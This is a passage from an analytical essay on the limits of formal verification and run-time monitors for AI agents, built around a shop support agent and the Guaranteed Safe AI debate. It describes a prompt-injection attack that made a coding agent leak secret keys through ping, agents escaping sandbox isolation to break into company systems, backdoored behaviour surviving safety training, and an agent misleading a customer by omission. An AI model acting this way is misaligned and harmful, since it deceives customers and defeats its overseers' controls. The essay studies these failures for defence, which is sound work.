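They describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but this is correct only if the violations are independent. If two policies describe the same danger and each returns 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 although the true probability is 0.5. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of about 0.40, so a long list of minor concerns can block an ordinary email.

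The budget also counts only the score at a run's last step. The leak policy returns 0 for any action that sends nothing outside, so if an agent sent a risky email and then ended with a harmless lookup, that policy would add nothing to the total. To prevent this, the policies would have to include the risk from earlier steps in later scores.

A more basic problem is that 0.6 is a ratio of sensitivity levels, and nobody has shown that 60% of such emails are violations. To calibrate the scores, a company would need many recorded runs in which people had marked the real violations. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the implementation they describe treats the scores as measures of severity, not probabilities. The scores can still help staff decide which actions to review first.

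### Dependent data and drift

All these bounds depend on numbers estimated from past runs. To support a per-step failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 independent steps without a failure. Thirty runs of a hundred steps provide 3,000 steps, but they aren't independent, because each step depends on what the agent has already read and done. If runs tend to go well or badly as a whole, the developer effectively has only thirty independent observations. Even if none of the thirty runs fails, the result is compatible, at the same confidence level, with failures in almost 10% of runs.

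Bensalem and colleagues discuss statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, though usually with wider margins of error. They know of none that handles dependent steps, different kinds of layers and failures of a shared model all at once. Combining the layers also combines their margins of error. They therefore describe their formulas as a target for certification and say developers can't yet use them to certify a real system.

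Even a good estimate can become outdated. A care home may rearrange its furniture or admit residents who use wheelchairs, and the language model may start producing kinds of plan that were absent from the test runs. Suppose an agent's success rate drops from 99.9% to 99% per step halfway through a run of a hundred steps. The probability of a safe run is then

0.999⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.58

instead of 0.905. The change at any single step is less than one percentage point and would be hard to notice. Kaptein and colleagues likewise warn that an agent's behaviour can shift gradually while every individual action stays below the threshold for intervention. They suggest tracking how each agent's scores are distributed over many runs, but a company would still have to decide how large a change should count as a problem.

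Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts to weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the assumptions causes only a small loss of safety. Engineers can measure such departures for speed or distance, but no comparable measure exists for the meaning of a plan.

Bensalem and colleagues also require developers to re-estimate the layers' success rates from new runs when they replace the language model. Unlike the shop's identity rule, these rates depend partly on how the particular model behaves.

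## Harm done through permitted actions

A monitor with accurate records and correctly translated rules can still allow harm, because its rules can refer only to certain facts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which an attacker hid instructions in a code file. The agent followed them, read secret keys from a configuration file, and ran ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Many commands that could send data to unknown places needed a person's approval, but the developers had mistakenly exempted ping. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker.

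A better rule, such as one that stops any command from sending out data labelled secret, would have prevented this leak. But no rule about recipients, amounts or labels can stop harms that depend on what a text leads its reader to believe.

### The vocabulary of a rule

Let v(x) be the list of facts about a proposed step x, including its history, that the rules can refer to. If two steps have the same list, every rule treats them alike:

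v(x) = v(y) ⇒ the monitor allows both x and y, or denies both

So a monitor can block a harmful step and allow a harmless one only if at least one of these facts differs between them.

The shop's outside-address rule depends on an email's recipient and the label of its text. An email to a customer passes if it contains only public information, such as the returns policy. The rule can't distinguish an honest explanation of that policy from a deceptive one when both have the same recipient and label.

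Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if a rule can express it in terms of typed actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the system's state. They say such rules can prevent harms such as unauthorised network traffic, irreversible payments, destroyed files and the theft of a model's weights. The containment theorem does not cover content-level properties, such as truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation, which depend on what the model's output means.

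This limit remains even when a program can read the text. An email's text is an argument of the tool call, so a program can easily search it for a card number, but no program can look up whether the email will mislead its reader. Tether's developers had to set aside many runs of coding agents for the same reason.

### A misleading email

A customer writes that a new kettle has stopped working and asks what to do. The shop's policy offers a refund or store credit. The agent replies, "Store credit is available immediately. Refunds can take up to 14 days." Both sentences are true and the reply breaks none of the shop's rules, but the agent leaves out that nearly all refunds arrive the next day. The customer, who needs a kettle this week and would rather buy it elsewhere, takes the credit.

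A program could catch some deceptive emails if the state it checks included more information. Suppose the agent had written that customers must ask for a refund within 14 days, when the real limit is 30. The shop could store its policy as data and require the agent to submit the number of days as a separate argument. The program could then compare 14 with 30 and block the email. The same method works for any statement that corresponds to a record.

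It does not work for the email about the kettle, because every statement in the email matches the records. The monitor would have to predict what the customer will conclude and identify which omitted fact would have changed the decision. The shop could allow only emails that staff have written in advance, but then the agent could no longer answer unusual questions, and it could still steer customers towards credit by choosing which approved texts to send.

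A second language model could judge whether each email is misleading. That may well be worth doing, but it can't provide the kind of guarantee that the refund rules have.

### Refunds that add up to a loss

Now suppose a group of fraudsters opens 400 accounts. From each account, they log in, order something, report that the parcel never arrived and ask for a refund of $180. Every refund is below $200, and they request only one per account. The identity and approval rules allow all 400 refunds, which cost the shop $72,000. A daily limit for each customer would allow them too.

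Dantas and colleagues warn of effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic", and they find that the guarantees of run-time monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. This isn't a limit of monitors in general, since a monitor can keep a running total for years. Let D be the amount the agent has refunded today without approval, and B a daily budget for the whole shop. The monitor allows another refund of x dollars without approval only if

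D + x ≤ B

and then adds x to D. The total starts each day at zero and no permitted refund can take it above B, so it never exceeds B. With a budget of $5,000, the fraudsters get 27 refunds on the first day, and then staff have to look at the next request.

The budget limits the loss but doesn't identify which claims are false. If a fire in a delivery van destroys 60 parcels, the budget will also make honest customers wait. Courier records would help more, because the monitor could block automatic payment for any parcel the courier has marked as delivered. This catches the false claims as long as the courier's records are right.

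A richer state therefore handles this case quite well if someone thinks in advance to track the total. But fraudsters who learn the budget can stay just below it by taking $4,900 a day, which adds up to $147,000 over thirty days.

### Two agents that each obey their rules

The shop adds another agent, which sends vouchers to customers who have had a bad experience. Without approval, the support agent may refund up to $200 and the voucher agent may give up to $200 in vouchers. The manager wants staff to approve any total above $200 for one complaint. A parcel arrives late, and the customer gets a $150 refund from one agent and a $150 voucher from the other.

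If r is the refund and u the voucher, the two monitors enforce r ≤ 200 and u ≤ 200. The manager wanted r + u ≤ 200, but the two limits don't guarantee that. Verifying each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each agent obeys its own limit.

The shop could lower both limits to $100. The sum would then always be acceptable, but the support agent could no longer refund $150 to a customer who gets no voucher. A shared record of the compensation for each complaint is better, because it blocks the combination of refund and voucher but still allows the $150 refund alone. The monitors must check and update this record in one indivisible operation. Otherwise both could read a total of zero at the same moment and both approve $150.

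Shared records are much less useful when agents influence each other through language. Suppose the support agent writes "threatened to post a bad review" in its notes on some complaints, and the voucher agent starts sending $50 to exactly those customers. The shop never meant to pay customers not to post bad reviews, but every amount is within the limit and the record contains no reason for the payments. Information-flow labels could show that the notes may have influenced the vouchers, but the voucher agent is supposed to read the notes, and judging whether it drew an acceptable conclusion from them again depends on their content.

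### Specifying the harm itself

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more ambitious approach, in which designers specify unacceptable outcomes as well as forbidden actions. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
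- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, as in the rule "No refund above $200 without approval." The rule "No customer gives up a refund because of a misleading email" concerns an outcome, so checking it also requires a description of how customers react to emails.

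The proposal allows for uncertainty about the world. Some uncertainty has known probabilities, and some does not. Designers can represent the latter with a set M of possible world models instead of a single one. In simplified form, the verifier accepts an output a if

P_m(harm | a) ≤ δ for every m in M

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want M to err on the side of caution. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately with a model that people can understand, they suggest listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the output to be safe for all of them.

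If M includes a customer who might misunderstand any email, the verifier rejects every email. If M includes only careful readers, the verifier may accept the misleading email about the kettle. A useful guarantee needs a set between these extremes, and nobody knows how to define one.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world in complicated ways. A weaker rule would forbid only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of customer complaints, but a capable agent that tries to reduce complaints may learn to mislead customers without their noticing.

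In the refund example, a world model can add a probabilistic bound on losses to the limit enforced by the running total. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a month and past data show that each has at most a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The expected number of false claims is then at most 30, and the chance of more than 45 is below 1%. If each claim is for at most $200, the shop can be 99% sure of losing no more than $9,000. But one group controls all 400 fraudulent accounts, so their claims are not independent. A cautious world model must allow for attackers submitting any claims they like, which makes the worst-case loss the whole budget, the same limit the running total already guaranteed.

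The approach is most useful for the refund and the voucher. If the specification limits the combined amount, a model that contains both agents would reveal the $300 payment before either agent started work. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars, where engineers can define safety for the whole vehicle even though they can't define what it means for the vision system to be correct. The vouchers for silence would still get through, because to block them the specification would have to define an improper reason for issuing a voucher.

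Errors in the world model also accumulate over a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps weakens to a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

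Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk from machines that synthesise DNA. According to Dickson, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require a simulation of the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a real body.

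Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on this approach, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. Researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

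This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one route to harm. A test of how viruses enter cells doesn't address DNA inserted directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools, which Dickson also mentions.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This reply is more convincing because the proof no longer depends on a model of human biology, but it leaves harm unspecified. The board decides which sequences are safe, and the machine enforces a rule about its own outputs, as the shop's monitor enforces a list of permitted actions.

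Critics and defenders largely agree that the approach is a poor fit for language. Dickson points out that a chatbot's designer can't know who will eventually read its answers, so it isn't clear whose mind the world model should describe. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains, which scientists understand and where individual differences average out.

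Ammann suggests a defence against an AI that hides messages in its answers. The AI must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. The shop could use this for a question with one right answer, such as "How many days do I have to return a kettle?", but not for a whole email, because there are many acceptable ways to write one. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how many bits the AI's choice of answer can convey, but a commenter points out that nobody knows how many bits are safe for a human reader.

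Dickson also objects that a proof describes one particular machine, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the desk is the same one. A customer using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of checking. Ammann replies that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can tie a proof to a system. These can establish which program is running, but not whether its world model is right.

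Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it was far beyond human experts. AI has improved dramatically at proofs, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. It has also improved at translating into formal language faster than Dickson's argument allowed for. No one has yet shown that AI can produce a sound and useful model of something as complicated as a human body or a conversation.

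Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal, objects that its supporters cite well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility but powerful general AI when explaining why the approach matters. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. The replies to Dickson partly support this criticism, since they work best where designers have narrowed the problem.

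### What the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, which Ammann directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. An AI "gatekeeper" would check what other AI systems proposed. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

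In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained its first big change. The programme had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the specialised machine learning it needed. By November 2025, Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

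ARIA then cancelled a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects finish. Researchers on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The main applications are now in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

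The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says the direction changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in 2027. It still aims to extend its tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and to specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

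ARIA changed course for reasons of speed and politics and did not report a failed attempt, so the change does not show that outcome guarantees are impossible. But the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems than its founders intended. Its new goals are closer to what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider realistic. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading example in 2025, would make it harder for an agent to get around the shop's monitor, but it would not affect the misleading email, the 400 refunds or the vouchers, which all pass through the monitor.

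### Guarantees at the boundary, other methods for the rest

Moon and Varshney defend the narrower position that formal guarantees cover only effects at the boundary. They compare their verified layer to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the control system fails. Besides a sandbox, they recommend alignment training and similar methods for what the model writes.

Under this division, the shop would enforce the refund budget and the shared compensation record at the boundary. Dickson's objections have little force here, because both are numbers in a database and the monitor needs no model of physics or psychology. The guarantee only limits how much the agents pay out, not how much of that money goes to people who deserve it.

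Preventing the misleading email and the vouchers for silence would depend on the model's training. A model that tries to be honest with customers would probably mention that refunds usually arrive the next day, even though no rule requires it. But this kind of training can fail without warning. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models kept deliberately hidden harmful behaviour through standard safety training.

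Statistical tests can at least measure how often a model misleads people. Moon and Varshney mention a method that puts confidence intervals on the rate of harmful replies in long conversations. The shop could have staff read a random sample of emails and estimate what share are misleading. The estimate can become outdated, and staff may miss the subtlest cases.

The layers can also fail together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was running internal tests of agents with weakened model safeguards. The agents got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A design that relies on training to make up for a weak sandbox, or on a sandbox to make up for weak training, can fail under conditions that weaken both.

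On the evidence so far, the narrower position is easier to defend, but its value depends heavily on the agent's job. A guarantee about tool calls covers most of what can go wrong with an agent that only moves money between accounts. A support agent spends most of its time writing to people, so much of the harm it can do falls outside that guarantee. The shop can prove a limit on what the agent pays and estimate how often its emails mislead. Moon and Varshney leave to future work a theorem that would combine these two kinds of result.
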